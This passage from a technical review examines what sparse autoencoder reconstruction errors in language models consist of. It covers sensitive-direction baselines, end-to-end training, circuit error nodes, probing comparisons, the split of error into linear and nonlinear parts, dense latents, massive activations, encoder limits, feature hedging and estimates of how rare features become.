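A third explanation is that random points are too mild a comparison, and the SAE need not have made any special mistake. Activations vary much more in some directions than in others, while a random error spreads its length evenly over all of them. Suppose that activations and reconstructions vary in only 200 of GPT-2 small's 768 dimensions, and that later layers respond only to those. The whole SAE error then lies in those 200 dimensions, but a random error has on average only 26 percent of its squared length there. If KL divergence grows with the squared length of the error within those dimensions, the SAE error increases it 3.8 times as much as a random error of the same length, which is within Gurnee's range.

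Stefan Heimersheim and Jake Mendel (2024), in *Activation Plateaus & Sensitive Directions in GPT2*, used a more realistic kind of randomness. They drew artificial activations from a normal distribution with the mean and covariance of real ones, and moved the original activation towards them. Moving a fraction $\alpha$ of the way from the original activation $x$ to an artificial one $x'$ gives $(1-\alpha)x + \alpha x'$. This scales down $x$ and so weakens every feature present on the token, which an SAE error need not do.

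Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, corrected this by adding the difference between two other activations:

$$x \leftarrow x + \epsilon\,\frac{r_1 - r_2}{\|r_1 - r_2\|}$$

Here $\epsilon$ is the length of the SAE error. In one version $r_1$ and $r_2$ are artificial activations with the covariance of real ones, and in another they are real activations from unrelated text. Lee and Heimersheim first reproduced Gurnee's gap with evenly spread random directions, but most of it disappeared with the new baselines. At layer 6, SAEs with a range of L0 values had nearly the same KL divergence as the artificial baseline. At other layers the match varied considerably, and they did not explain why. Heimersheim later noted on the earlier report that he had become less confident in its results on sensitive directions.

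Gurnee's measurement therefore stands, but the replies remove most of the reason for calling SAE errors pathological. They do not make the errors harmless. If the linear representation hypothesis holds, the difference between two real activations is a sum of feature directions:

$$x_1 - x_2 = \sum_i \left(a_i(x_1) - a_i(x_2)\right) v_i$$

An SAE error thus does roughly as much damage as adding and removing an arbitrary mixture of features. This is evidence against the error being mostly noise in directions that the model ignores. The result does not show that the error consists of features, because the artificial activations, which match real ones only in mean and covariance, did about the same damage. A stricter baseline would use the covariance of the SAE errors themselves, since training may have removed more error from some directions than from others.

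Later layers may also respond differently to a reconstruction for reasons other than missing features. Heimersheim and Mendel found that small changes to a real activation barely affect GPT-2's output. In one example, the KL divergence stayed near zero until they had rotated the activation by about 40 degrees. Random activations had no such plateau. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) tests sums of SAE latents as artificial activations. Copying statistical and geometric properties of the latents made these sums more like real activations, but they still lacked the plateaus. Real activations therefore have some structure that these sums do not reproduce, and a reconstruction may lack it too, since it is also a sum of latents.

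### Training on the loss gap

An SAE can be trained directly to preserve the model's predictions. Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024) did this with end-to-end SAEs in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*. During training, they replaced the model's activations with the SAE's reconstruction, ran the remaining layers, and updated only the SAE. The loss was the KL divergence between the model's outputs with and without the replacement, plus a sparsity penalty. It had no term for the reconstruction error at the SAE's own layer.

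This leaves the SAE free to produce the right output by the wrong route. For instance, a latent might exploit a transformation in a later layer that the intact model uses for another purpose. Braun and colleagues therefore trained a second version with an extra penalty on the squared error at all later layers. They compared both with standard SAEs on GPT-2 small, starting with 46,080 latents in each case. Three SAEs at layer 6 had similar loss gaps:

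| Training method | L0 | Latents in use | Loss gap (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 69.4 | 26,000 | 0.145 |
| End-to-end | 27.5 | 22,000 | 0.144 |
| End-to-end with later layers | 36.8 | 15,000 | 0.125 |

At equal L0 values between 50 and 300, both new versions had less than 45 percent of the standard SAE's loss gap. Neither a wider dictionary nor twice as much training data noticeably improved the standard SAE. A standard SAE must therefore use some of its latents to reconstruct parts of the activations that matter little for the model's predictions.

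End-to-end training takes 2 to 3.5 times as long, because every step runs the rest of the language model. The version that trains only on the output also reconstructs activations much worse at its own layer and every later one, so the spliced model probably reaches similar predictions by a different computation. Its latents also vary between training runs with different random starting points. The version with the additional penalty largely avoids the poor reconstruction, and its errors in the later layers are close to those of a standard SAE.

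The loss gap is also a less independent check on an SAE that was trained to reduce it. Braun and colleagues acknowledge this risk but argue that the gap is worth optimising because an explanation of a network ought to account for its performance.

Lee and Heimersheim extended the error vectors of end-to-end SAEs beyond their actual length and measured the effect on the model's output. The KL divergence stayed low up to a length of about 50, then rose sharply. The average distance between two activations at that layer is 82. Training had therefore reduced the loss gap by moving the error into directions where it has little effect on the output, within limits. The latents did not affect the output more strongly than those of standard SAEs. Lee and Heimersheim had expected a stronger effect, and they caution that comparing the two types of SAE at equal L0 may be unfair.

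End-to-end SAEs can have a low loss gap despite a large reconstruction error. FVU therefore cannot substitute for the loss gap, and a low loss gap is not evidence that the SAE has found the features missing from a standard dictionary.

### Error nodes in circuits

Researchers also use SAEs to trace how a model reaches a particular output. They draw a graph, called a circuit, whose nodes are latents and whose edges are the effects of one latent on another. The latents do not fully reconstruct the activations, so the graph also needs nodes for the reconstruction errors. These error nodes contribute to the computation, but nobody can say what they represent.

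Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, studied how Pythia-70M, a small language model, chooses verb forms. After "The athlete that the managers like", for instance, the next verb should agree with "athlete", not "managers". They split every activation into latents and an error at the attention outputs, MLP outputs and residual stream of each layer. They then estimated how much each node affected the choice of verb and kept those with large effects. To test a circuit, they set every node outside it to its average value and calculated

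$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}$$

where $m$ is the model's average preference for the right verb form, $M$ is the full model, $C$ is the circuit, and $\varnothing$ is the model with all nodes at their averages. The formula has the same form as loss recovered, with averages in place of zeros.

Marks and colleagues found that fewer than 100 nodes in a circuit of dictionary features accounted for most of the behaviour being studied, whereas a circuit of neurons needed about 1,500 to account for half. They call this comparison unfair because the smaller count includes error nodes, each of which is an entire vector. The errors made up only 1 to 15 percent of the variance, but removing those in the residual stream severely disrupted the model and limited how well any circuit could perform. Removing the errors of the attention and MLP outputs did less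 harm. *RelP* (2025), which estimates each node's effect differently, reports the same pattern.

Such a small share of variance may matter so much for two reasons. First, removing the residual-stream errors at all layers amounts to splicing in many SAEs at once, so the damage can build up from layer to layer, which a single-layer splicing test doesn't measure. Second, the information that decides the verb may make up only a small part of the activation's variance. The latents in the circuit are still essential, because removing just a few of them eliminated the model's ability to do the task, even with every error node left in place.

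*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) builds Anthropic's attribution graphs using cross-layer transcoders, which are relatives of SAEs. An SAE reconstructs a single activation, while a transcoder predicts an MLP's output from its input. In the cross-layer design, each latent can contribute to the MLP outputs of its own layer and all later ones. A transcoder's error therefore includes failures to reproduce a computation as well as failures to represent an activation.

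The largest transcoder for an 18-layer research model had 10 million latents, an L0 of 88 and a normalised error of about 11.5 percent. The largest for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a 2024 commercial model, had 30 million latents, an L0 of 235 and a normalised error of 21.7 percent. When the transcoder replaced all MLPs of the 18-layer model, the most likely next token matched the original model's in half of the test cases. The test used only tokens that the original model predicted correctly with less than 80 percent confidence, which left out the easiest cases.

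To study a single prompt, Ameisen and colleagues add the errors back, which makes the output exactly right again. They measure how much the graph then relies on error nodes with two scores. The completeness score is the share of the input to the graph's nodes that does not come from error nodes, with more weight on nodes that influence the output more. The replacement score is the share of influence on the output that traces all the way back to the prompt through latents. The remaining influence starts at an error node. For one example prompt they report these values:

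| Transcoder | Completeness | Replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-layer | 0.80 | 0.61 |
| Separate for each layer | 0.78 | 0.37 |

On this prompt, error nodes supply about a fifth of the input at a typical step, but they are the source of 39 percent of the influence on the output with the cross-layer transcoder and 63 percent with separate transcoders. Their share of the influence is larger because a path has several steps, any of which can lead back to an error node. If 80 percent of the input at each step comes from known sources and a path has 2.3 steps, about $0.80^{2.3}$, or 60 percent, of the influence traces back to the prompt. With 78 percent and 3.7 steps, it is 40 percent. The calculation is rough because the path lengths are averages that Ameisen and colleagues give for the two designs on another prompt, but the results are close to the replacement scores.

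The share can be much higher on unusual text. In one example, a user hid a request for malware in a jumble of misspellings and odd capitals, and Claude 3.5 Haiku refused. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so Ameisen and colleagues could not trace where the refusal came from. They attribute part of the problem to dictionaries too small to have a latent for every concept the model represents. The scrambled prompt was also unlike the transcoder's training text, which would make the reconstruction poor even if the dictionary had all the latents it needed.

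The scores leave out how the model computes which earlier tokens to attend to, which is a large part of the computation. The graphs take this attention as given, so even a graph with no error nodes would be an incomplete explanation.

### Probes on latents and on raw activations

Another way to look for lost information is to train a probe, a simple classifier that predicts some property of the text from the model's activations. If a probe on the raw activations detects a property well and a probe on the latents does not, the latents may have lost that information.

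Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, compared probes on SAE latents with methods that use raw activations. They tested both on 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, such as whether a headline made the front page or whether a sentence is grammatical. They used Gemma 2 9B with the Gemma Scope SAEs, and repeated the main tests on Llama 3.1 8B. For each task, the SAE probe used the 16 or 128 latents whose average values differed most between the two classes. The other methods, which included logistic regression and small neural networks, used the raw activation of the last token.

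SAE probes did better than the competing methods on only 2.2 percent of the datasets. Kantamneni and colleagues also tested whether SAE probes would help a researcher who tries several methods and keeps the one that does best on validation data. That procedure selected an SAE probe on 14 of the 113 tasks, but the average test score fell slightly. SAE probes gave no overall advantage when training examples were scarce, one class was rare or some labels were wrong, and they often did worse when the test text differed from the training text.

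An earlier Anthropic study reported a small advantage for SAE probes that combined latents from all tokens of a text. Kantamneni and colleagues found that such probes beat last-token baselines on 19.6 percent of 60 datasets. Much of this apparent advantage came from limiting the baselines to the last token, since the share fell to 8.7 percent when the raw-activation probe could also combine information from all tokens.

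These results are only indirect evidence that features are missing. A probe trained on raw activations uses the task's labels to find the best direction, while the SAE learned its latents without those labels. Selecting 128 latents also discards any information spread over the others. Kantamneni and colleagues note that even a dictionary of the model's true features might offer only a mild advantage over ordinary probing.

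A latent can also roughly match a concept but detect it poorly. One latent for the phrase "living room" separated positive from negative examples almost perfectly in English, with an AUC of 0.99. (AUC is the probability that a classifier ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance.) On French translations its AUC was only 0.64, because it responded mainly to the English phrase.

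Kantamneni and colleagues found that a higher L0 helped their probes, while width made relatively little difference across dictionaries of about 16,000 to 1 million latents. If the SAEs had failed mainly because they lacked room for rare features, wider dictionaries should have helped more. The pattern fits better with the SAEs missing faint features, which the sparsity penalty can exclude at any width. But most of the tasks concern fairly ordinary properties, so they provide little evidence about very rare features.

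Gao and colleagues did find a benefit from width when they allowed each probe just one latent. On 61 classification tasks with GPT-2 small, the best single latent generally predicted the answer better in wider SAEs. The two results are compatible because a wider dictionary can have a single latent that more closely matches a concept that a narrower dictionary already describes with several latents.

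In one case a single latent did better than a probe on the raw activation. Kantamneni and colleagues found a latent in the 1-million-latent SAE that appears to respond to ungrammatical text. They had three large language models label 1,000 sentences from a standard grammar dataset, and the majority vote differed from the dataset's label on 25 percent of them. On the disputed sentences, the latent agreed with the vote more often than a raw-activation probe trained on the faulty labels did. The SAE had never trained on those labels, so it had not learned their errors as the probe partly had.

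A more direct test would train the same kind of probe on $x$ and on $\hat{x}$. Both vectors have the same number of dimensions, so the test would not require selecting latents. If the probe on $\hat{x}$ did worse, the SAE would have removed information about the probed property or made it harder to read. A splicing test would still be needed to find out whether the model uses that information.

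## What is the unexplained part made of?

Engels and colleagues tried to predict SAE errors from the activations. A linear formula predicts a good part of the error, and that part shrinks as SAEs get wider. At some layers, the rest hardly shrinks. But both parts can have several causes, so we can't tell from the split alone how much of the error comes from missing features.

### Predicting the error from the activation

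Engels and colleagues used public SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, all models from 2024. They ran the models on 300 passages of 1,024 tokens and dropped the first 200 tokens of each, because SAEs reconstruct early tokens more easily. This left about 247,000 activations. They fitted each regression on 150,000 of these and tested it on the other 97,000.

The first regression predicts only the size of the error. It looks for one vector $u$ such that

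$$\|x - \hat{x}\|^2 \approx u \cdot x$$

plus a constant. Engels and colleagues report that this predicts 70 to 95 percent of the variance in the squared error, although the share is lower in the first few and last few layers. On Gemma 2 9B, the identity of the token, the number of active latents, the length of the activation and the model's loss were all much worse predictors. Token identity did better than the activation only in the first few layers.

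The second regression predicts the whole error vector with a matrix $B$. This splits the error into two parts:

$$x - \hat{x} = \underbrace{Bx}_{\text{linear error}} + \underbrace{(x - \hat{x} - Bx)}_{\text{nonlinear error}}$$

The linear part accounts for 15 to 72 percent of the variance in the error, depending on the SAE. Its share is smaller for wider SAEs and for SAEs with a higher L0. "Linear" and "nonlinear" describe how each part of the error relates to the activation. They do not mean that one part consists of linear features and the other of nonlinear ones.

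The Gemma Scope SAEs' reconstructions are about 10 percent too short, but this cannot explain all of the linear error. If $B$ only corrected their length, $Bx$ would point in the same direction as $x$, and the cosine similarity between them is only about 0.5. A cosine of 0.5 means that about a quarter of the squared length of $Bx$ lies along $x$, so shortness may explain some of the error.

### How each part changes with width

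The two parts are uncorrelated, so the FVU is the sum of a linear and a nonlinear share. Suppose one SAE has an FVU of 0.30, half of it linear, and a wider one has an FVU of 0.20, a quarter of it linear. The nonlinear share is 0.15 in both, so all the improvement comes from the linear share, which falls from 0.15 to 0.05.

Engels and colleagues found that, at a fixed L0, the nonlinear share stayed about constant as SAE width grew more than tenfold. This held at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B and layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, the layers with the most SAEs. At four other layers the share fell somewhat, but few SAEs were available there, so the size of the fall is uncertain. Raising the L0 reduced the share even at the layers where raising the width did not.

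They then extrapolated the layer 20 curves to unlimited width, using a horizontal line for the nonlinear share and a power law with a floor for the total. The floor lies above the line, which implies that some linear error would remain however wide the dictionary. Like any fitted floor, this one is uncertain because it depends on extrapolating beyond the widths measured.

Large and small SAEs also fail on the same tokens. A larger SAE's squared error on a token is roughly a multiple of a smaller SAE's, with the same multiple for every token, though the fit gets worse as the difference in width grows. In a sample of 100 tokens, the linear error shrank with width while the nonlinear error mostly stayed the same. One explanation is that these activations have a component that neither SAE can reconstruct. But the correlation could also come from passages full of rare technical terms, which might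 contain many features that both SAEs lack.

### A model with three sources of error

To explain these results, Engels and colleagues assume that an SAE learns the $N$ most common features and write the three parts of its error as a sum:

$$x - \hat{x} = \underbrace{\sum_{i>N} a_i v_i}_{\text{missing features}} + \underbrace{D(x)}_{\text{dense component}} + \underbrace{I(x)}_{\text{introduced error}}$$

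The dense component $D(x)$ could be noise or structure that the model uses, while $I(x)$ covers the SAE's mistakes with features it has learned.

If the error consists mainly of missing features, a linear probe should predict its size. Take two perpendicular features that always have strengths 3 and 2 when present. The probe $u = (3, 2)$ gives 9 for the activation (3, 0), 4 for (0, 2) and 13 for (3, 2), which are exactly the squared lengths. Features with varying strengths make the prediction less accurate. For strengths that follow a Poisson distribution with mean 1, the formula in the paper gives a correlation of 0.90, or 82 percent of the variance. (The paper prints 0.73, apparently because of an arithmetic slip.)

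A linear map can also recover the missing part of the activation itself if the missing features have their own directions, because it only has to keep those directions and discard the others. Engels and colleagues assume that no linear map can predict the introduced error, since the SAE is a nonlinear function of the activation. They conclude that linear error consists mostly of missing features and the dense component, and nonlinear error mostly of introduced error. On this account, the nonlinear share stays constant because wider SAEs make about as many mistakes as narrower ones with the features they have learned.

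### Testing the difference between the two parts

Engels and colleagues repeated the size prediction for each part of the error, using 329 SAEs. A linear probe predicted the squared length of the linear error better than that of the nonlinear error. It predicted the squared length of the full activation almost perfectly, as one would expect if activations were sums of one-dimensional features.

They also trained a new SAE on each part of the error from a 16,000-latent SAE at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, where the two parts were about equal in size. After about 100 million tokens, the new SAEs had an FVU of 0.54 on the linear error and 0.59 on the nonlinear error. The latents learned from the linear error also scored about 5 percentage points higher on an interpretability test, in which a language model writes a description of each latent and then uses only the description to predict where the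 latent is active.

Both results fit the idea that linear error contains more missing features, but they would also be likely if it contained none. Linear error is $Bx$ by definition, so if activations are sparse sums of features, it is a sparse sum too:

$$Bx = \sum_i a_i\,(Bv_i)$$

The sum can include every feature in the activation, even those the SAE has learned, so an SAE trained on $Bx$ could find interpretable latents for features that the original dictionary already covers. The difference in FVU is also small. An SAE can explain 41 percent of the variance in the nonlinear error, which is hard to reconcile with the view that this part contains no sparse structure.

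A third test added each part back to the reconstruction and spliced the result into the model. Adding either part reduced the loss gap roughly in proportion to the part's size, though linear error perhaps had a slightly larger effect. The later layers are therefore sensitive to the nonlinear part too.

The last test checks whether the regressions can tell a dense component from introduced error when both are known. Engels and colleagues took reconstructions from an existing SAE and treated them as activations, because they are sums of known latents. They then passed these artificial activations through the same SAE again. Masking some of its latents imitated missing features, Gaussian noise in the SAE's input imitated a dense component, and Gaussian noise in its output imitated introduced error. The correlations between the noise they added and the amounts they estimated were:

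| Where the noise was | Estimated dense component | Estimated introduced error |
|---|---|---|
| Input of the SAE | 0.98 | 0.14 |
| Output of the SAE | 0.10 | 0.90 |

The method separates the two kinds of noise well under these conditions, but a real SAE's errors, unlike Gaussian noise in the output, probably depend on the features active on the token. The method also failed on sums of random vectors, so it relies on some property of how learned latents are arranged.

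### What linear and nonlinear error can contain

An SAE can have purely linear error without missing any features. If every reconstruction is exactly 90 percent of the activation $x$, the error is $0.1x$, which a linear map predicts perfectly. Engels and colleagues acknowledge the general problem that their method underestimates introduced error and overestimates the dense component to the extent that the introduced error is linearly predictable.

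Predicting the size of an SAE's error does not show whether the error contains features, either. Suppose the errors are pure noise, with a squared length of about 100 on computer code and 20 on ordinary prose. If the activation has a direction that distinguishes code from prose, a probe along that direction predicts the size of the error very well, even though the error contains no features.

Conversely, nonlinear error can contain missing features. Suppose that an SAE reconstructs the features it has learned perfectly, that missing features make up a share $f$ of the variance, and that they are spread over the same directions as the learned ones. A fraction $f$ of the variation in every direction then comes from missing features, so the best linear guess at the missing part is $fx$. The linear error is $f^2$ of the total variance, and the nonlinear error is $f(1-f)$:

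| Missing share $f$ | Linear share of variance | Nonlinear share of variance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.09 | 0.21 |
| 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.16 |
| 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.09 |

All the error here comes from missing features, but most of it is nonlinear. This cannot fully explain the error at the middle layers, where the nonlinear part stayed about constant while the total fell. Unless introduced error grew by just enough to compensate, the features that the wider SAEs learned there must lie mostly in directions that other features use little.

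That argument applies only to features that at least one SAE in the comparison learned. Features too rare for any of them to learn would add the same amount of error at every width, so they could be part of the constant nonlinear share. The measurements are therefore consistent with dark matter, in Olah's sense, in both parts of the error.

The nonlinear error also depends closely on the SAE. A linear map of $x$ can reproduce $x$ exactly, so any part of $x - \hat{x}$ that it fails to predict must come from $\hat{x}$. Apart from its sign, the nonlinear error is therefore the part of $\hat{x}$ that no linear map of $x$ can reproduce. This may be why $\hat{x}$ linearly predicts 50 percent of the nonlinear error, a figure that Engels and colleagues call potentially misleading. The reconstructions of earlier components, which are more independent, predict 4 to 14 percent of the nonlinear error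 and 6 to 10 percent of the total error.

### Dense signals

An SAE poorly reconstructs a signal that is spread thinly over many directions. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) models a simplified version of this case, in which an activation is the sum of one stable direction and Gaussian variation over many others. For example, if the stable part has length 10, and the variation has the same average squared length (100) spread evenly over 400 perpendicular directions, then the standard deviation in each of those directions is 0.5.

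If the training loss adds 1 for each active latent, activating a latent for one of the 400 directions lowers the loss only where the variation exceeds 1 in size, or two standard deviations. An SAE that followed this rule perfectly would use about 18 extra latents per token and capture only 26 percent of the variation. The stable direction, which contributes as much to the squared length of the activation as this variation does, needs only one latent.

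Language models appear to have dense signals. Many SAEs contain dense latents, which are active on more than a tenth of all tokens, and researchers had suspected these were artefacts of training. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (Sun, Stolfo and colleagues, 2025) tested this at layer 25 of Gemma 2 2B. The researchers removed the subspace spanned by an SAE's dense latents from the activations and trained a new SAE on what was left. The new SAE learned far fewer dense latents. Removing the subspace of an equal number of other latents did not have this effect, and training for longer did not make dense latents disappear.

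Some of these latents have recognisable roles. They track the distance from the start of a sentence or paragraph, promote next tokens that begin with a particular letter, or affect how spread out the model's predictions are. Others seem to change meaning from text to text. Sun and colleagues used one group of these to steer the model's output, then had another language model compare the results with examples of what had activated the latents. The second model called 2 to 5 percent of the comparisons unclear when the examples came from the same text, and 53 to 80 percent when they came from other texts.

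Dense latents often come in pairs that point in opposite directions. Sun and colleagues take each pair to represent a single line, since a latent can't be negative and a signal that can be positive or negative therefore needs two. Gao and colleagues, who saw such pairs in SAEs for GPT-2 small, had conjectured that they are a failure of training, in which the SAE uses one latent to cancel the other's false activations. The removal experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations, because in both the main latent of the pair tracks something real in the activations.

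Sun and colleagues explained fewer than half of the dense latents they found. They suspect that some are noisy mixtures of sparse features. Removing the subspace would eliminate such mixtures too, so the experiment does not show that every dense latent follows a dense signal.

These latents are also part of the reconstruction, so they do not measure how much dense structure remains in the error. Gao and colleagues offer a hint that some remains there. In GPT-2 small, two of the densest latents track position in the text, and TopK probably stops them from activating at low values. Those low values would then end up in the error, probably as linear error, which is a further reason not to equate linear error with missing features.

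### One direction with most of the variance

Massive activations, which are unusually large values in a few dimensions on a few tokens, produce an extreme case of structure that is hard to divide into sparse parts. They can put most of the variance along a single direction, the first principal component. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) found that this component held 70 to 99.9 percent of the variance at the middle layers of ten language models.

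This affects FVU as a measure. If the component holds a share $w$ of the variance and the SAE reconstructs it almost exactly, then

$$\text{FVU} \approx (1-w)\,\text{FVU}_{\text{rest}}$$

where $\text{FVU}_{\text{rest}}$ is the share left unexplained in all other directions. For Qwen 2.5 7B, Delisle and Tan trained SAEs that explained 99.96 percent of the total variance but left 33 percent of the variance outside the first component unexplained.

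The distortion is small for the SAEs that Engels and colleagues studied. In Gemma Scope and Llama Scope, the error outside the first component is typically 1.02 to 1.05 times the reported FVU. In the newer Gemma Scope 2, it is about 2.1 times the reported FVU, so the published values for that release understate the error outside the first component.

Massive activations also cause errors. A TopK SAE often reconstructs the first component from dozens of latents that each point partly along it, so their contributions in other directions have to cancel. On tokens with massive activations in three of the models, about 63 of the 64 active latents were aligned with the component to some degree, leaving almost none to represent the rest of the activation.

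Delisle and Tan measured this effect by training SAEs on activations without the first component and adding it back to the reconstruction afterwards. This reduced the error in the other directions by 34 percent in Qwen 2.5 7B, but by less than 5 percent in the other models. Most of the error therefore has another cause. The standard SAEs in these experiments left 12 to 33 percent of the variance outside the first component unexplained. They were small, with at most 33,000 latents, and were trained on at most 5 million different activations, so better-trained SAEs would probably leave less.

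### Nonlinear representations

The model may also represent some properties in ways that a sum of fixed directions cannot reproduce well. Engels and colleagues cite work that found "onion-like" representations, which do not lie in a linear subspace, in small recurrent networks. In their model of the error, such representations are part of the dense component.

Their regressions cannot identify this kind of structure. If an SAE has no latents for a circular feature that occupies its own plane, the error is the activation's projection onto that plane, which is a linear function of the activation. If the SAE approximates the circle with a few latents, the remaining error is mostly nonlinear. The same feature can therefore appear in the linear or the nonlinear part of the error, depending on how well the SAE has learned it.

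The activation's squared length can be predicted almost perfectly, which is some evidence that nonlinear representations do not dominate. But the common and strong features contribute most to that length. A nonlinear component with only a few percent of the variance would hardly affect the prediction but could still be a large part of the SAE's error.

### Encoders that miss the best sparse code

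Even a dictionary with every true feature gives a poor reconstruction if the encoder chooses the wrong latents or assigns them the wrong strengths. In *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders*, O'Neill and colleagues prove that an SAE's encoder is too simple to recover all sparse codes exactly, even when the activation contains enough information to do so.

A small example shows why. Suppose three features have directions in a plane, 120 degrees apart, so that $v_1 + v_2 + v_3 = 0$. If at most two are present at once, with positive strengths, every activation has exactly one correct code. When active, the detector for the first feature computes $w \cdot x + b$. It must output 1 for $v_1$ and 2 for $2v_1$, so $w \cdot v_1 = 1$ and $b = 0$. It must also output 1 for both $v_1 + v_2$ and $v_1 + v_3$, so $w \cdot v_2 = w \cdot v_3 = 0$. Since the three directions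 sum to zero, this implies $w \cdot v_1 = 0$, which contradicts $w \cdot v_1 = 1$.

The theorem establishes that a gap exists but does not show that it is large. A simple encoder can come close to the right answer when features are nearly perpendicular and few are present at once. On synthetic data with 16 features in 8 dimensions, O'Neill and colleagues found that computing the sparse code by optimisation recovered the true strengths over 10 percent better than an SAE. The gap between simple and more powerful encoders was larger with 1,000 features in 200 dimensions.

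One study compared encoders on GPT-2 small, using dictionaries of 16,896 latents. The standard encoder had a normalised error of 0.061 at an L0 of 36. An encoder with one extra hidden layer had an error of 0.055 at an L0 of 31, which is about a tenth less error with fewer active latents. The comparison used a ReLU SAE, and the newer TopK and JumpReLU designs may gain less from a better encoder.

To test the encoder in the newer Gemma Scope SAEs, Engels and colleagues kept each dictionary fixed and replaced its encoder with gradient pursuit, which searches for a good combination of latents separately for each activation. They allowed it as many latents on each token as the original encoder used. This inference-time optimisation reduced the FVU by 3 to 5 percent and left the nonlinear share almost unchanged.

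This result is hard to reconcile with the researchers' interpretation. Choosing better strengths reduced the linear error rather than the nonlinear error, which should have fallen if it came mainly from wrongly estimated strengths. The dictionary had gained no new features, so at least that portion of the linear error was not due to missing features. Engels and colleagues suggest that the procedure corrects easy mistakes, such as reconstructions that are too short.

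The experiment still gives only a lower limit on how much of the error comes from the encoder. Gradient pursuit adds latents one at a time and may not find the best combination. The dictionaries were also trained together with the simple encoder, so they may work better with it than with any replacement. *Rational Sparse Autoencoder* (2026) reports further evidence that published SAEs do not reach the lowest possible error for their L0. Its modified SAE had a lower reconstruction error than 47 of 51 benchmark SAEs for the small model Pythia-160M at matched L0.

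An SAE with lower reconstruction error may not represent the features better. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, describes tests on synthetic data in which encoders similar to gradient pursuit reconstructed activations well but recovered the true features poorly. Because the true features' directions overlap, a latent for the wrong feature can reduce the error.

### Latents that mix features

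An SAE also introduces error when one latent represents parts of several features. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) show in *Feature Hedging* that this happens when an SAE has fewer latents than there are true features and some features tend to occur together. They argue that both conditions almost certainly hold for SAEs trained on language models.

Suppose two perpendicular features, $v_1$ and $v_2$, each have strength 1, and $v_2$ occurs on half of the tokens with $v_1$ and nowhere else. If an SAE with one latent uses it for $v_1$ alone, the squared error is 1 on tokens with both features and 0 on tokens with only $v_1$, which averages to 0.5. If the latent instead adds $v_1 + 0.5\,v_2$, the squared error is 0.25 on every token with $v_1$. Merging the features halves the average error, so training favours it, but the reconstruction then contains part of $v_2$ on tokens where $v_2$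 is absent.

This error is $(a_2 - 0.5\,a_1)\,v_2$, where $a_1$ and $a_2$ are the strengths of the two features. It is a linear function of $x$, so a linear map of the activation predicts it completely. Hedging can therefore produce introduced error that the regressions of Engels and colleagues classify as missing features or a dense component. Adding a second latent would correct the merged latent's mistake as well as supply the missing feature. Since Chanin and colleagues found that hedging is more severe in narrower SAEs, part of the improvement from widening a dictionary may come from repairing existing latents.

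Absorption is a different kind of mixing, and it need not add any error. It affects pairs of features where one implies the other, as "is the word *short*" implies "starts with S". An SAE could activate a separate latent for each feature, but it needs one fewer active latent if the latent for *short* also includes the "starts with S" direction and the "starts with S" latent stays inactive on that word. *A is for Absorption* (2024) proves for a simple model that the reconstruction remains perfect at every degree of absorption, while the sparsity penalty falls as absorption increases.

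Absorption is a poor explanation for unexplained variance, though it makes latents unreliable as detectors of features. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* reports that increasing the width from about 4,000 to 65,000 latents improved reconstruction, and so left less variance unexplained, in every SAE design that one benchmark compared, but made absorption worse in all but one of them.

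## How rare do the features get?

Some of an SAE's reconstruction error comes from features for which it has no latent. Nobody can count those features directly, so researchers have looked at what models know, which concepts get a latent as SAEs grow, and how often each latent fires. All three suggest a long tail of rare features, but estimates of its shape disagree, and part of the measured tail comes from the SAEs rather than the models.

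### San Francisco's coffee shops

In his note on dark matter for Anthropic, Olah observed that the 13-million-feature SAE had features for some neighbourhoods in San Francisco, while Claude could answer questions about small coffee shops and street intersections. He presumed that each neighbourhood has at least a hundred such businesses, streets and parks, which would mean at least a hundred times as many features, or more than a billion, each correspondingly rarer. He added that Claude knew who he was, but the SAE was far from having a "Chris Olah" feature. He also suggested that there might be features for memorised text, which could be numerous and extremely rare.

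The argument counts things that the model knows and assumes that each has its own feature. A model could instead represent a thing by combining more general features. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which the features "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would be enough to identify New York City. Street intersections are weak evidence for the same reason. A grid of 100 streets crossing 100 others has 10,000 intersections, but 200 street features can describe them all.

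Coffee shops are a better example because a shop's name and address can't be deduced from more general facts. But the model's weights could still map the tokens of the name directly to features such as "café" and "Mission District", without a separate feature for the shop.

However, combinations can be ambiguous. If an activation has to represent a bakery in one neighbourhood and a bar in another, a sum of the four general features doesn't show which business is where. A separate feature for each business would, so a model may well have dedicated features for things that it often needs to keep apart. Olah's hundredfold estimate is therefore neither an upper nor a lower limit. It shows that a model has enough knowledge for a very long tail of features, but doesn't establish that the tail exists.

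### Which concepts get a latent

Templeton and colleagues tested coverage more systematically on Claude 3 Sonnet, Anthropic's mid-sized model of March 2024. They trained three SAEs on its middle layer, each explaining at least 65 percent of the variance. To check for a concept, they gave the model a short prompt such as "The physicist Richard Feynman" and took the five latents with the highest values on the last token. Claude wrote a description of each latent, and a person judged whether any description was specific to the concept, so a latent for mid-20th-century physicists in general would not count.

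Claude 3 Sonnet could list every London borough and name dozens of streets in many of them, but the widest SAE had latents for only about 60 percent of the boroughs. The test could miss a latent that ranked sixth or lower or that Claude described badly, so the true share may be somewhat higher.

Templeton and colleagues then compared coverage with how often a concept's name occurs in text similar to the SAEs' training data. They used 100 to 200 concepts from each of four groups: chemical elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables. Common concepts almost always had a latent and rare ones mostly did not, with a similar threshold in all four groups. The threshold depended on the number of live latents. In each SAE, a concept had an even chance of a latent at a frequency slightly below one divided by that number:

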